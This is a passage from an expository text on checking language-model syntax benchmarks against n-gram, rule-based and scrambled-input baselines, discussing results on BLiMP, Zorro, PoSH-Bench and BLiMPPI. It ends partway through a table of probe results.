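The last step showed that "who is" came from ordinary questions. Kam and colleagues recommend that anyone who claims a system has learned something from data also identify what it learned from.

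A single marker may not explain the whole result. In *Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited*, Berwick et al. (2011) reran the relabelling test on Reali and Christiansen's corpus and questions. The bigram model's score fell from 96% to 69%, with 16% wrong and 15% undecided. On the questions written by Kam and colleagues, it fell to 20%.

Berwick and colleagues conclude that the double use of "who" and "that" seems to explain the original success. It explains a large part, but a model that is right four times as often as it is wrong must still have some other cue. They point out that nearly all the original questions ended similarly, often with a single adjective such as "happy", while the later ones had more varied endings. The less varied items may have given the model more common word pairs to use.

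Once a designer has found a marker, the language model can take a version of the test without it, such as the object relatives. If the model passes where the baseline can't, the marker doesn't explain that result. Another remedy is to offer more than two choices. Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023), in *How poor is the stimulus?*, cite Kam and colleagues as a reason for doing so. They start from a statement such as "The dog who has seen a boy did try" and form six questions by moving or copying different auxiliaries. Two of them are:

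- Grammatical: "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?"
- Ungrammatical: "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?"

"Who has" occurs in both sentences, so it can't serve as a marker. The sentences differ only in their first word, and "try", the word that shows which sentence is right, comes eight words later. A 5-gram model's window is too short to include both words, so its choice depends on how often openings such as "did the dog" and "has the dog" occur in its training data.

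Yedetore and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers on speech addressed to children and gave them groups of six such questions. The LSTMs preferred the correct question in 12% of groups and the Transformers in 6%, while random choice would give about 17%. Both most often preferred the kind of question that begins with "Has" in this example (39% of groups for the LSTMs and 31% for the Transformers).

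### Choosing the length, the smoothing and the units

Most recent n-gram baselines use five words. A longer window can detect longer cues, but only if the corpus is large enough to contain the sequences. Reali and Christiansen also tested a trigram model, and Berwick and colleagues found that in all but one of the 100 question pairs, none of the three-word sequences occurred in the corpus. The trigram model therefore relied on its bigram and single-word estimates, and it scored about the same as the bigram model. Relabelling lowered its score from 95% to 74%.

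Reporting the score for every n-gram length, from one word upwards, helps researchers find the cue. If the score jumps when the model goes from single words to pairs, they know to look for a marker bigram. If it rises only at four or five words, the cue is longer.

Reali and Christiansen's smoothing gives equal weight to the pair and to the single word, which makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Researchers now more often use Kneser-Ney smoothing, available in the program KenLM. This method considers how many different words a word follows, not just how often it occurs. "Francisco", for example, may be frequent in a corpus but nearly always follows "San", so Kneser-Ney smoothing gives it a low probability after other words.

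How the text is split into words can matter more than the smoothing. The transcripts used by Kam and colleagues treat "she's" as a single word. "Crying" occurred only after "you", "she's" and "he's", so the corpus contained no example of "is crying", although "she's crying" and "he's crying" are contracted forms of the same construction. Splitting off "'s" and treating it as "is" would have produced different counts.

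An n-gram model can also use parts of speech instead of words. It can then learn, for instance, that verbs often follow pronouns, even if a particular pronoun and verb never occur together. This makes it a better check on neural networks, which also generalise from one word to similar ones. Reali and Christiansen trained a small neural network on parts of speech and found that after "Is the boy who" it predicted a verb much more strongly than an adjective. Berwick and colleagues counted 2,504 cases in the corpus of a pronoun followed by a verb, and 250 of a pronoun followed by an adjective. The network's preference could therefore come from these pairs alone.

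The categories have to be fine enough for the test. This scheme labelled "is", "was" and ordinary verbs all as verbs, and put "who" in the same category as "her". A model trained on these labels can't distinguish questions that differ only in which auxiliary they use.

An n-gram model can also use characters as its units, which lets it pick up on word endings. *BLiMPPI* (2026), a set of minimal pairs for words such as "ever" in several languages, uses both word and character models as baselines. Its n-gram models averaged 63.2% accuracy, which is a more informative baseline for a language model than the 50% expected from guessing.

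### Counting ties

The two questions in a pair often contain the same words in a different order. If none of the word pairs that distinguish them occurred in the corpus, the two versions tie, as with "Is the wagon your sister is pushing red?" and the ungrammatical "Is the wagon your sister pushing is red?" Changing the smoothing wouldn't necessarily help. Kneser-Ney smoothing gives an unseen word pair a probability that depends partly on its first word and partly on its second, but both versions contain the same first words and the same second words, so they still tie.

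Rounding errors can hide such ties. Adding the same logarithms in a different order can make one sum slightly larger, so the program reports a choice where there was none. Treating very small differences as ties avoids this.

How a researcher scores ties can change the conclusion. The baseline scores 35% on the object-relative test if ties count as wrong, 60% if each tie counts as half a point, and 70% if ties are excluded. Counting ties as half a point gives the fairest single figure to compare with the 50% chance level, because guessing on the tied items would give the same score on average. The researcher should also report the number of ties, because 50 ties out of 100 mostly show that the corpus was too small for the test.

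### Training the baseline on the same text

The baseline should learn from the same text as the language model. If it learns from much less, it may fail only because its text lacks word pairs that occur thousands of times in the language model's training data. If it learns from different text, it may pass by using a word pair that was rare in the language model's training data.

Researchers who train their own language models can train the n-gram baseline on exactly the same text. For example, *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) altered the function words of a corpus in several ways, and trained both GPT-2 Small and a 5-gram model with Kneser-Ney smoothing on each altered version. The researchers made the same changes to the test sentences. If a change made the two sentences in a pair identical, they removed that pair from every version of the test, so that all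 the models were tested on the same pairs.

Yedetore and colleagues also trained a 5-gram model on the same speech to children as their neural networks, to check that the networks had learned the text well. They compared perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the cross-entropy and is lower for better predictions. The 5-gram model had a perplexity of 24.37, the LSTMs 20.05 and the Transformers 19.69. The networks predicted speech to children better than the 5-gram model did, but they still preferred the wrong questions.

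Comparisons between languages need a further adjustment, because some languages and scripts take more bytes to express the same content. *BLiMPPI* corrects for this when it sets the amount of text for each language. Without the correction, a baseline could do worse in one language only because its training text contained less information.

### When the training text is enormous or secret

Training an n-gram model on the text behind a large language model used to be impractical. According to Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, a table of every five-word sequence in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens would take up 28 terabytes. Their system instead stores the position of every token, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. All occurrences of "who is" are therefore next to each other in the list, and the program counts them by finding the first and the last, usually in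 less than 20 milliseconds. Liu and colleagues indexed 5 trillion tokens this way.

Anyone can query a public version of infini-gram. The corpora listed in its *API Endpoint* include several large collections of web text and a corpus of about 4.6 trillion tokens for OLMo 2, an open language model. A researcher testing OLMo 2 can therefore look up how often a word pair occurs in the model's own training data.

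This doesn't require training a complete n-gram model. For the question about the crying boy, the bigram formula uses only eleven counts: those of the six distinguishing word pairs, those of the words "who", "is", "crying" and "hurt", and the total number of tokens. A test with 100 sentence pairs would require at most about 1,100 queries, and fewer if the items share words.

The system can also use the longest stretch of preceding text that occurs anywhere in the corpus, instead of a fixed number of words. This predicts ordinary text well, giving the actual next token a probability above one half in 47% of cases, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model. But it isn't suitable for scoring sentences on its own, because it gives zero probability to any word that never followed that exact stretch in the corpus. Liu and colleagues deal with the zeros by combining it with a neural language model. A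 baseline can't include a neural model, which might supply the knowledge of syntax that the baseline is supposed to lack, so it is better to fix the length and smooth the counts.

Researchers also need to check what the index counts. Infini-gram matches case-sensitive tokens, so "Who is" at the start of a question doesn't count towards "who is". In web text, this would remove much of the accidental help from ordinary questions. The marker would remain, because web text also contains many relative clauses with "who is", and a model could still pass using that pair alone.

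If a company keeps its training data secret, the best substitute is a large collection of similar text. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, indexed 46 terabytes of text, including web pages collected between January and March 2025. Their index takes up 44% as much space as the text and can count short phrases within 0.4 seconds. It searches for characters instead of tokens, so a query for "who is" also finds "who isn't" unless it ends with a space. Counts for common word pairs are probably similar in most large web collections, but counts for rare pairs may differ, so a researcher should check that the result holds in more than one collection.

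The same indexes can show whether the test sentences are online. Liu and colleagues removed documents that overlapped heavily with their evaluation text, because otherwise the n-gram model could copy the answers. Xu and colleagues found that several common benchmarks had leaked into web text, including up to 40% of the items in SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. A language model trained on that text could have memorised the items too.

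### What a failed baseline rules out

An n-gram model's failure shows only that cues within n words, as estimated from that corpus, are not enough to pass the test. A larger corpus might contain the missing sequences. Kam and colleagues report that larger corpora, with speech to older children, brought only modest improvements for object relatives and questions with "do". But those corpora were tiny compared with the training data of current language models.

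Other cues don't depend on neighbouring words. Fitz, in *Statistical Learning of Complex Questions*, compared bigram and trigram models with a learner that also recorded which words tend to come before others in a sentence, at any distance. Like the n-gram models, this learner had no representation of phrases. All three learned from 20,000 sentences of a small artificial language resembling English. None of these sentences was a question with a relative clause. Each model then had to arrange the unordered words of such a question.

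The shortest questions were easy for all three learners. On questions with an object relative, such as "Is a cat that a boy is chasing jumping?", neither n-gram model got any right. The learner that also used information about which words tend to come first got 71% right. If Fitz had tested only the n-gram models, their failure would have looked like good evidence that the task required phrase structure.

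## Checking a whole benchmark with n-gram models and hand-written rules

A benchmark averages the scores from dozens of small tests, or paradigms. A model can earn a good average mostly on paradigms that need no syntax, so researchers have to run a baseline on each paradigm separately to interpret the average.

### BLiMP and its 5-gram baseline

Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) published such a baseline with their benchmark, *BLiMP*. They grouped its 67 paradigms into 12 phenomena and filled the templates from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. When they asked people to choose the better sentence from each pair in a sample, individuals chose the intended one 88.6% of the time.

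The baseline, a 5-gram model trained on 3.1 billion tokens of English, got 61.2% of the pairs right. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues quote 60.5%, but the BLiMP paper reports 61.2%, which matches the average of the scores for the 12 phenomena, weighted by the number of paradigms in each. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model got right for six of the phenomena.

| Phenomenon | Example | 5-gram | LSTM | GPT-2 |
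|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive agreement | "Many girls insulted themselves / herself" | 47.9 | 91.7 | 99.6 |
| Negative polarity | "The truck has clearly / ever tipped over" | 45.5 | 51.7 | 78.9 |
| Determiner-noun agreement | "Rachelle had bought that chair / chairs" | 70.0 | 85.4 | 93.3 |
| Islands | "Which bikes is John fixing?" / "Which is John fixing bikes?" | 57.2 | 46.6 | 70.6 |
| Argument structure | "Rose wasn't disturbing / boasting Mark" | 71.9 | 73.2 | 78.3 |
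| Irregular forms | "Aaron broke / broken the unicycle" | 79.5 | 89.1 | 84.1 |

GPT-2 scores similarly on argument structure and negative polarity, but it beats the 5-gram model by only 6 points on argument structure, compared with 33 on negative polarity. Its negative polarity score is therefore much better evidence that it uses more than neighbouring words.

Warstadt and colleagues conclude from the low baseline scores that word statistics over short distances are probably not enough to solve BLiMP. That is right for the benchmark as a whole, but they extend it to every phenomenon, and the 5-gram model beat the LSTM on islands. (It had learned from about 37 times as much text, so the comparison favours it.)

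The 5-gram model beat GPT-2 in some paradigms. One argument-structure paradigm contrasts verbs that take an object with verbs that don't, as in "toured that art gallery" and "coped that art gallery". The 5-gram model scored 91% on it and GPT-2 scored 49%. One island paradigm contrasts "David would cure what snake?" with "What would David cure snake?" The 5-gram model scored 96% on it, GPT-2 77% and the LSTM 32%. Since a model that sees only five words at a time can score high on both paradigms, a high score on either wouldn't be evidence of syntactic knowledge.

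### Baselines that score far below 50%

Eight of BLiMP's paradigms test whether a determiner matches its noun. When the two are adjacent, as in "that chair", the 5-gram model's accuracy averages about 87%. With an adjective between them, as in "those lucky guys", it averages about 52%, because a given three-word sequence is much less likely to appear in the model's training text than a given pair. The neural models' accuracy drops by only 3 to 5 points.

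The contrast is sharper for subject-verb agreement. In four of its six paradigms, the verb directly follows the subject, and the 5-gram model does nearly as well as the neural models. The other two have an attractor, as in "The sisters who met Cheryl bake", and the 5-gram model's accuracy falls far below chance (50%). GPT-2's accuracy is also 22 points lower with an attractor, but stays above chance.

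If a baseline scores far below 50%, the cue it uses favours the wrong sentence. A language model that scores well on the same items does so despite that cue, which makes its success more convincing. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues estimate that about half of BLiMP's paradigms are uninformative in the same way as the adjacent agreement items.

Two paradigms on questions and gaps show how misleading a comparison with chance can be. In one, the sentence is complete and needs "that", as in "Danielle finds out that many organizations have alarmed Chad". In the other, an object is missing and the sentence needs "who", as in "Nina has learned who most men sound like". The wrong version of each sentence uses the other word.

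| Correct word | 5-gram | LSTM | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "that" | 83% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| "who" | 18% | 43% | 56% | 77% |

The 5-gram model mostly prefers "that", whether or not the sentence has a gap. GPT-2 beats this baseline by 14 points on the first paradigm and 38 points on the second, so its score on the second is better evidence that it is sensitive to the gap, even though, compared with chance, it seems to have mastered the first and to be almost guessing on the second. Warstadt and colleagues use these paradigms to warn against drawing conclusions about a grammatical rule from only one of them. A model that has simply learned to prefer "that" will do badly on the second paradigm.

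### BabyBERTa against two 5-gram models

The BLiMP baseline learned from different text than the neural models. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues avoided this mismatch when they tested BabyBERTa, a small Transformer that other researchers had trained on about 5 million words of speech to children. They trained one 5-gram model on the words of the same corpus and another on its part-of-speech tags, then ran all three models on BLiMP and on the 23 paradigms of Zorro.

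| | Zorro | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| BabyBERTa | 78.91% | 60.72% |
| Word 5-gram | 63.44% | 50.72% |
| Tag 5-gram | 57.59% | 37.93% |
| Paradigms where at least one 5-gram model beat BabyBERTa | 11 of 23 | 23 of 67 |

BabyBERTa averages 15 points higher than the word 5-gram on Zorro, but at least one of the two simple models outperformed BabyBERTa in almost half of the paradigms.

These figures come from the paper's tables, which disagree with its text in two places. The text gives the number of BLiMP paradigms as 21 instead of 23. It also gives 78.91% as the word 5-gram's score on Zorro, but the summary table and the appendix both list that as BabyBERTa's score. The second error affects the argument because Vázquez Martínez and colleagues compare 78.91% with the 60.5% they quote for BLiMP's own 5-gram model, and take the gap as a sign that Zorro is a much weaker benchmark. The correct figures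 are 63.44% for Zorro and 61.2% for BLiMP, so most of the gap disappears. Their other evidence still suggests that Zorro is easier, since the 5-gram models beat BabyBERTa on a larger share of Zorro's paradigms than of BLiMP's.

The tag model's low average is probably misleading too. "Himself" and "herself" have the same part of speech, so the model cannot distinguish two sentences that differ only in that word. It scored 1.95% on the Zorro paradigm that tests this contrast, which suggests the scoring counted ties as errors. Giving half a point for each tie would bring that score close to 50%.

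At least one of the two 5-gram models was right 83.43% of the time on Zorro and 68.32% on BLiMP. The researchers take the high figure as another sign that surface properties are enough to solve many items. However, two models guessing independently would reach 75%. Two models with the same average Zorro scores as these would reach about 84% if their errors were unrelated, so the combined score adds little to the separate ones.

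### Rules that use only words and positions

An n-gram model can't express a rule about the third word from the end or the total number of plural nouns. To test such rules, Vázquez Martínez and colleagues wrote a simple one for each paradigm, using only word positions, word endings, sentence length or the presence of particular words. The rules averaged 93.97% on Zorro and 84.35% on BLiMP, with perfect scores on 14 paradigms in each benchmark. The table compares the rules with the other models on six Zorro paradigms.

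| Paradigm | Rule for choosing the sentence | Rule | Better 5-gram | BabyBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object questions | The second word is "the" | 100% | 100% | 98.75% |
| Adjunct islands | The third-last word is "the" | 100% | 66.1% | 56.15% |
| Superlatives | It contains "more" or "fewer" | 100% | 82% | 64.55% |
| Reflexive binding | The fourth-last word ends in "-ing" | 100% | 45.9% | 89.4% |
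| Agreement across a prepositional phrase | The second word ends in "-s" exactly when the third-last is "are", "were" or "do" | 98.4% | 50% | 72.85% |
| Gender of reflexives | It contains "himself" | 52.75% | 49.15% | 51.75% |

BabyBERTa's lead of more than 40 points over either 5-gram model on reflexive binding is not strong evidence of syntax. The template always puts an "-ing" word in the same place in the grammatical sentence, and the rule gets every pair right by checking only that place. The rule does not work on the gender paradigm, where the right choice depends on knowing which names belong to men and which to women. A high score there would not be evidence of syntax either, because this is knowledge of vocabulary.

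The people who wrote the rules could see which sentences were correct before choosing what to look for. A language model lacks this advantage, and training on ordinary text doesn't teach it to score a sentence higher because its third-last word is "the". A perfect score for the rule shows that the items are too uniform to exclude it, but not that any model uses it. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues don't claim that models use these rules, though they say the possibility is hard to exclude. The danger is greater for a classifier trained on labelled items from the same templates, because it could learn the rule from the labels.

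A low score for a rule can also be misleading. On BLiMP's two attractor paradigms, the rules scored only about 50% and 55%, although matching the verb to the first noun would solve both. The researchers kept their rules simple and acknowledge that more complicated ones could have solved every paradigm.

### Sentences from linguistics publications

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend LI-Adger as an alternative to templates. LI-Adger is a collection of sentences from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and David Adger's textbook *Core Syntax*. It has eight plausible handmade sentences for each of 519 sentence types, along with native speakers' acceptability ratings. The researchers formed 2,391 minimal pairs from it.

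The two sentences in a pair can differ in length. The grammatical "It seems that Melissa is happy" is a word longer than the ungrammatical "Melissa seems that is happy", so its total log probability includes an extra negative term. One measure that corrects for this is the Syntactic Log-Odds Ratio, or SLOR:

SLOR(sentence) = [log P(sentence) − log P₁(sentence)] / N

P(sentence) is the probability the model assigns to the sentence, P₁(sentence) is the product of the overall frequencies of its words, and N is the number of words. In an invented example, a four-word sentence has a log probability of −28 and the log frequencies of its words add up to −36, so its SLOR is (−28 + 36) / 4 = 2. If a rarer noun lowers both totals by 4, the SLOR is still 2. When two sentences contain the same words in a different order, P₁ and N are the same for both, so SLOR and log probability always rank them the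 same way.

A trigram model scored with SLOR did about as well on LI-Adger as the BabyBERTa models, and nearly as well as RoBERTa, a larger Transformer, trained on 10 million words. This comparison is less controlled than the one on Zorro, because the trigram model was trained on 100 million words of British English. Still, it shows that a simple model can match a small neural one even when the test sentences are varied and written by hand.

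People rate the eight sentences of a type fairly consistently, with scores that vary by 0.288 standard deviations on average. The neural models' scores varied more, by 0.451 to 0.554. The trigram model was closest to people when scored by log probability (0.331) and furthest from them when scored by SLOR (0.599), although its probabilities were the same. How closely a model resembles people can therefore depend on the formula used to score it.

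The ratings also show that some pairs in the collection contrast only weakly. The collection labels "Sarah accurately counted the change" ungrammatical and "Sarah counted the change accurately" grammatical, but people rated the two almost equally (1.21 and 1.23 on a standardised scale). A model that chose the first would lose a point for a preference that many speakers might share.

### Above chance and below the baseline

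PoSH-Bench, from 2026, makes it possible to compare simple and neural models trained on the same text. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, test question formation and three other phenomena that linguists have used in the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. The benchmark has nine subcategories, each with 500 template-generated pairs. These are examples of the four phenomena:

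- **Question formation:** "Will the man who did read the book leave?" against "Did the man who read the book will leave?"
- **Islands:** "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" against "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?"
- **Binding:** "The boy said the girl likes herself" against "The boy said the girl likes himself"
- ***Wanna*:** "When do you wanna laugh?" against "Who do you wanna laugh?"

The researchers built corpora of 10, 30 and 50 million words to approximate what children hear by age five. About three quarters of the text was transcribed speech, and the rest was simple writing such as children's stories. They then removed direct evidence, meaning sentences that show the correct rule. For question formation, they deleted questions with a relative clause attached to the subject (0.22% of sentences). For binding, they deleted sentences with at least two nouns or pronouns before a reflexive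 (0.067%). They did not identify direct evidence to remove for the other two phenomena.

The researchers manually checked 1,000 possible leaks for each phenomenon and found no actual leaks for question formation and six for binding. They also made versions of the corpora with direct evidence put back at its natural rate, and Wikipedia corpora of the same sizes. The table shows accuracy after training on the filtered corpus of 50 million words.

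| Phenomenon | 5-gram | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 61.4% | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| Question formation | 56.9% | 45.8% | 53.8% |
| Binding | 43.1% | 55.4% | 65.1% |
| *Wanna* | 74.6% | 63.6% | 84.9% |

As a reference, Yang and colleagues also prompted GPT-5.4 to pick the grammatical sentence in each pair. It scored between 91.6% and 100% on the nine subcategories, so the items have recognisable answers. Its scores aren't directly comparable with the others, because it picked a sentence in response to a prompt instead of assigning probabilities to the sentences.

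The Transformer's scores on all four phenomena are significantly above 50%, even with 10 million words. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that it can learn hierarchical regularities from indirect evidence alone. On question formation, however, the 5-gram model did better with every filtered corpus:

| Training text | Words | 5-gram | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child-oriented, filtered | 10M | 60.7% | 53.4% | 55.7% |
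| | 30M | 56.8% | 50.6% | 54.7% |
| | 50M | 56.9% | 45.8% | 53.8% |
| Child-oriented, with direct evidence | 10M | 51.5% | 53.5% | 55.0% |
| | 30M | 52.7% | 50.3% | 53.3% |
| | 50M | 50.1% | 48.2% | 54.1% |
| | 100M | 57.5% | 45.1% | 51.9% |
| Wikipedia | 10M | 57.5% | 56.2% | 61.0% |
| | 30M | 58.3% | 55.5% | 59.2% |
| | 50M | 57.7% | 53.9% | 58.7% |
| | 100M | 47.0% | 53.8% | 60.4% |

A test against chance rules out guessing but not the use of short word sequences, because a model that relies only on these can also score above 50%. For the filtered corpora, the Transformer's scores on question formation are therefore not evidence of hierarchical structure, however small the p-value.

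On most of the other corpora, the Transformer leads instead, by up to 13 points. The 5-gram model is ahead again on the child-oriented corpus of 100 million words. Many of these differences are small, and the standard deviation of the Transformer's results across training runs is as high as 3.5 points. The results for question formation don't show a consistent advantage for either model.

Even the score for a single phenomenon can combine opposite results. With the filtered corpus of 50 million words, the Transformer scored 58.9% on questions with a subject relative clause, like the example above, and the 5-gram model scored 48.4%. On object relatives, such as "Will the man who the boy did see leave?", the Transformer scored 52.8% and the 5-gram model 62.4%. The Transformer was also about 10 points behind when these questions left out "who". It may well have learned something about subject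 relatives that a 5-gram model can't, but the category average hides this.

The binding result is less impressive when split in the same way. On the subcategory with sentences like "The boy said the girl likes herself", the Transformer scored 79.9% and the 5-gram model 35.8%. Matching the reflexive to the nearest noun gives the right answer in that example. Both models scored about 50% on the other subcategory, which includes sentences like "The boy said the girl's dad likes himself", where the learner has to work out which noun heads the phrase.

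### Splitting a benchmark pair by pair

Paradigms are natural units when the items come from templates. *BLiMPPI* takes most of its 12,866 pairs, in 33 languages, from real sentences, so it also divides the pairs by whether a 5-gram model gets them right. The 5-gram model averages 63.2%, compared with 92.0% for the 12 multilingual models. The multilingual models score 94.5% on the pairs that the 5-gram model gets right and 87.7% on the rest.

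The gap shrinks as models get larger, from 13.1 points in the smallest Gemma model to 2.8 in the largest, which scored 96.1% on the pairs that the 5-gram model got wrong. Short word sequences therefore can't explain most of the largest model's success. However, some of the pairs that the 5-gram model got right probably contain no useful cue, because a baseline that guessed at random would still get half the pairs right.

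The baseline average also hides large differences between languages. The 5-gram model scored 89.5% in Finnish, 62.3% in English and 34.1% in Persian. A language model scoring 90% would therefore barely beat the 5-gram model in Finnish but far exceed it in Persian. Whether a 5-gram model solved a pair predicted the language models' errors better than any other factor the researchers examined. They recommend n-gram baselines as standard practice for linguistic benchmarks.

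### Do successes count for more than failures?

Alex Warstadt and Samuel Bowman argue that positive results from models are more informative about language learning than negative ones. If a model with no advantage over a child learns a piece of grammar, this proves that such learning is possible, whereas a failure may be due to some peculiarity of that model.

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues reply that the argument depends on trusting the test. If a model can pass without the knowledge in question, its success is inconclusive too. They point out that the argument would also make the trigram model as suitable a model of language acquisition as BabyBERTa, since it did about as well on LI-Adger.

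The requirement that the model have no advantage over a child is also hard to meet. Bazin and colleagues note that most models in such studies go through their training text several times, often three to ten, while a child hears each utterance once. A model trained on a corpus of 100 million words can therefore process up to a billion words.

One genuine success would outweigh any number of failures, but the Transformer's result on question formation in the filtered corpora doesn't count as one, because a 5-gram model does better. The result also doesn't show that the rule is unlearnable from that text, since another network or a longer training run might learn it.

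### Report the margin for each paradigm

For each paradigm, a researcher should report the language model's score, the baseline's score and the difference between them. The baseline's score should be the highest score among the simple models tried, since a word model and a tag model can fail on different items.

A model's lead over the baseline isn't enough, because the baseline can be worse than guessing. On BLiMP's agreement items with an attractor in a relative clause, BabyBERTa scored 35.6% and the better 5-gram model scored 30.4%. BabyBERTa was about 5 points ahead, but the attractor still led it to the wrong answer on most pairs. A score should count as evidence of syntax only if it is clearly above both the baseline and 50%, and no simple rule gives the same answers.

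Averaging the margins would bring back the original problem. In PoSH-Bench, putting direct evidence back into the 50-million-word corpus changed only about 0.3% of its sentences, but the 5-gram model's score on *wanna* fell from 74.6% to 5.8%. All 500 *wanna* pairs come from two templates, so a change in a few word counts could probably reverse most of the answers at once. The drop on *wanna* pulled the 5-gram model's average over the four phenomena down from 59.0% to 43.5%. The Transformer's average margin therefore rose from 10 to 23 points, even though its own average fell by 2 points.

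## Scrambling the words: in training, in adaptation or at test

A scrambled-input baseline gets all the words of a sentence but not their order, making it the reverse of an n-gram model. Researchers call three different procedures "scrambling" and use them to answer different questions.

| What the researcher scrambles | What stays in normal order | Question |
|---|---|---|
| All the text a model learns from | The test sentences, and usually any later training | How much can a learner get without word order? |
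| The sentences used to adapt a finished model, or the prime | The text the model first learned from, and the test sentences | Do the words alone produce the effect? |
| The test sentences | All the training text | Does the task need word order at all? |

Scrambled pretraining takes by far the most compute, since it means training a new model. Adaptation takes little compute. Gauthier and Levy (2019), in *Linking artificial and human neural representations of language*, trained BERT further on scrambled text for only 250 steps, to find out which kinds of internal state best matched brain scans of people reading. Kodner and Gupta later used scrambled adaptation as a baseline for a priming test.

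Scrambling the test sentences needs no training, but it doesn't suit every minimal pair. If the two sentences contain the same words in different orders, scrambling makes them indistinguishable, and every model will score about 50%. If they differ only in the last word, researchers can scramble the words before it. A model that still prefers "are" to "is" after "cabinet the to keys the" didn't need word order to choose the verb.

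In a priming test, the researcher can scramble the primes but not the target. Once scrambled, the PRIME-LM primes "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney" and "A pilot bought an attorney a pie" differ only in the word "for" and in length. If the Priming Effect remains, one of those two differences must be enough to produce it.

Shuffling the sentences in a corpus, rather than the words within them, removes the connections between sentences but leaves the syntax of each one intact.

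### What survives a random permutation

Scrambling a sentence keeps all its words, their endings and the sentence's length. A scrambled baseline can therefore use shared words, typical vocabulary, word frequency and length as cues, but not word position or most adjacent word pairs.

A few word pairs survive by chance. A sentence of n different words has n! possible orders. To count the orders that keep one particular pair together, treat the pair as a single word, which leaves n − 1 items and (n − 1)! orders. The probability that the pair survives is

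(n − 1)! / n! = 1/n

Randomly shuffling a sentence of n words keeps each adjacent pair with probability 1/n, which is 1/3 for three words and 1/30 for thirty. The sentence has n − 1 such pairs, so the average number that survive is (n − 1)/n. For nine words that is 8/9 of a pair, so a set of 20 nine-word sentences keeps about 18 of its original pairs on average.

Repeated words make some pairs more common in scrambled sentences. The object relative "The cake that the baker baked impressed the customers" contains "the" three times, and any of the three can follow "that", so the pair "that the" appears in a third of the sentence's permutations. It is equally likely in permutations of the subject relative "The baker that baked the cake impressed the customers", because the words are the same. Scrambling therefore leaves some instances of "that the" but stops the pair from distinguishing the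 two kinds of relative clause. Scrambled object relatives can differ from scrambled subject relatives only if the designer filled the two templates with different words.

Sometimes the words also suggest how they fit together. Gauthier and Levy point out that if a sentence contains "ranch", "rancher" and "dressing", "ranch" is more likely than "rancher" to modify "dressing", whatever the word order.

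### Choosing how to scramble

Scrambling methods differ in how much word order they preserve. The table shows four of them applied to "the keys to the cabinet are on the table".

| Method | Result | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Full permutation | cabinet the table on keys the are the to | The words (and, by chance, "the table") |
| Shuffled blocks of three words | on the table the keys to the cabinet are | Word order within each block |
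| Shuffling within windows of three words | to the keys are the cabinet table on the | Each word's approximate position |
| Reversal | table the on are cabinet the to keys the | Every phrase, in mirror image |

The researcher must also decide whether to draw a fresh permutation for each sentence or use a fixed one for all sentences of the same length. A fresh permutation makes the text less predictable for any learner, because nothing in the sentence determines the new order. For a sentence of nine different words, it adds at most log₂(9!) ≈ 18.5 bits, or about 2 bits per word. A rise in surprisal on freshly scrambled text is therefore weak evidence about the model. Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models*, avoid this problem by using one permutation for each sentence length.

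A fixed permutation is a poor choice for sentences from a template, though. If all the sentences have nine words, it moves "that" to the same new position in each one, which just creates another template. Using a new permutation for each sentence removes this positional cue.

A single random scrambling can raise or lower the score by chance, so a small test needs several. The researcher can scramble each test sentence many times and average the scores, or repeat the whole adaptation with new permutations. Capital letters and punctuation can also reveal the original order. For example, a capitalized "The" in the middle of a scrambled sentence shows which word came first. Mayer Martins and colleagues put all words in lower case and remove the punctuation.

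### RoBERTa trained on shuffled text

In the best-known experiment on scrambled pretraining, reported in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) trained versions of RoBERTa on 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia. RoBERTa is a Transformer that learns by filling in hidden words from the words on both sides. They shuffled each sentence so that no word kept its place. In other versions they shuffled blocks of two, three or four words.

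They also built baselines with even less information. One was trained on words drawn at random from the whole corpus, so the words in a sentence were no longer related. Another was trained on normal text but had no position embeddings, which encode each token's position. A third had no pretraining.

The researchers then trained every model further on ordinary language tasks, with the words in normal order. The table gives accuracy on three of them. In QQP, the model judges whether two questions mean the same thing. MNLI is the inference task that McCoy and colleagues used to train their systems. In PAWS, the model judges whether two sentences that share most of their words are paraphrases, so word order should matter.

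| Pretraining | QQP | MNLI | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal text | 91.3% | 86.1% | 94.5% |
| Blocks of four words shuffled | 91.4% | 83.8% | 94.3% |
| Single words shuffled | 91.0% | 82.6% | 89.7% |
| Words drawn at random from the corpus | 85.6% | 71.9% | 58.6% |
| Normal text, no position embeddings | 87.8% | 63.4% | 57.2% |
| None | 81.5% | 65.7% | 56.6% |

The model trained on shuffled words scored only 3.3 points below the normal one on average. Sinha and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit of pretraining comes from learning which words occur together in sentences.

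The tasks may still require word order, because the models could have learned about order from the later training. To check, the researchers shuffled the words in that training too and tested on normal sentences. The normally pretrained model's accuracy fell by only 3 points on QNLI, a question-answering task, but from 94.5% to 72.0% on PAWS. Solving PAWS does require word order, and the models learn much of what they need to know about order from its training examples.

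### Trained probes and tests that train nothing

Sinha and colleagues also measured syntax in the pretrained models directly. They trained probes to recover each sentence's structure from the models' internal states, and they ran behavioural tests of agreement and related phenomena, which involve no further training. The first two rows of the table show the percentage of words that the probe attached correctly. The last three show the percentage of correct choices in the behavioural tests, where guessing would score 50%.

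| Measure | Normal text | Blocks of four shuffled | Single words shuffled | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, web text | 80.4 | 78.0 | 69.3 | 74.2 |
| Probe, Penn Treebank | 87.0 | 85.6 | 79.4 | 80.1 |
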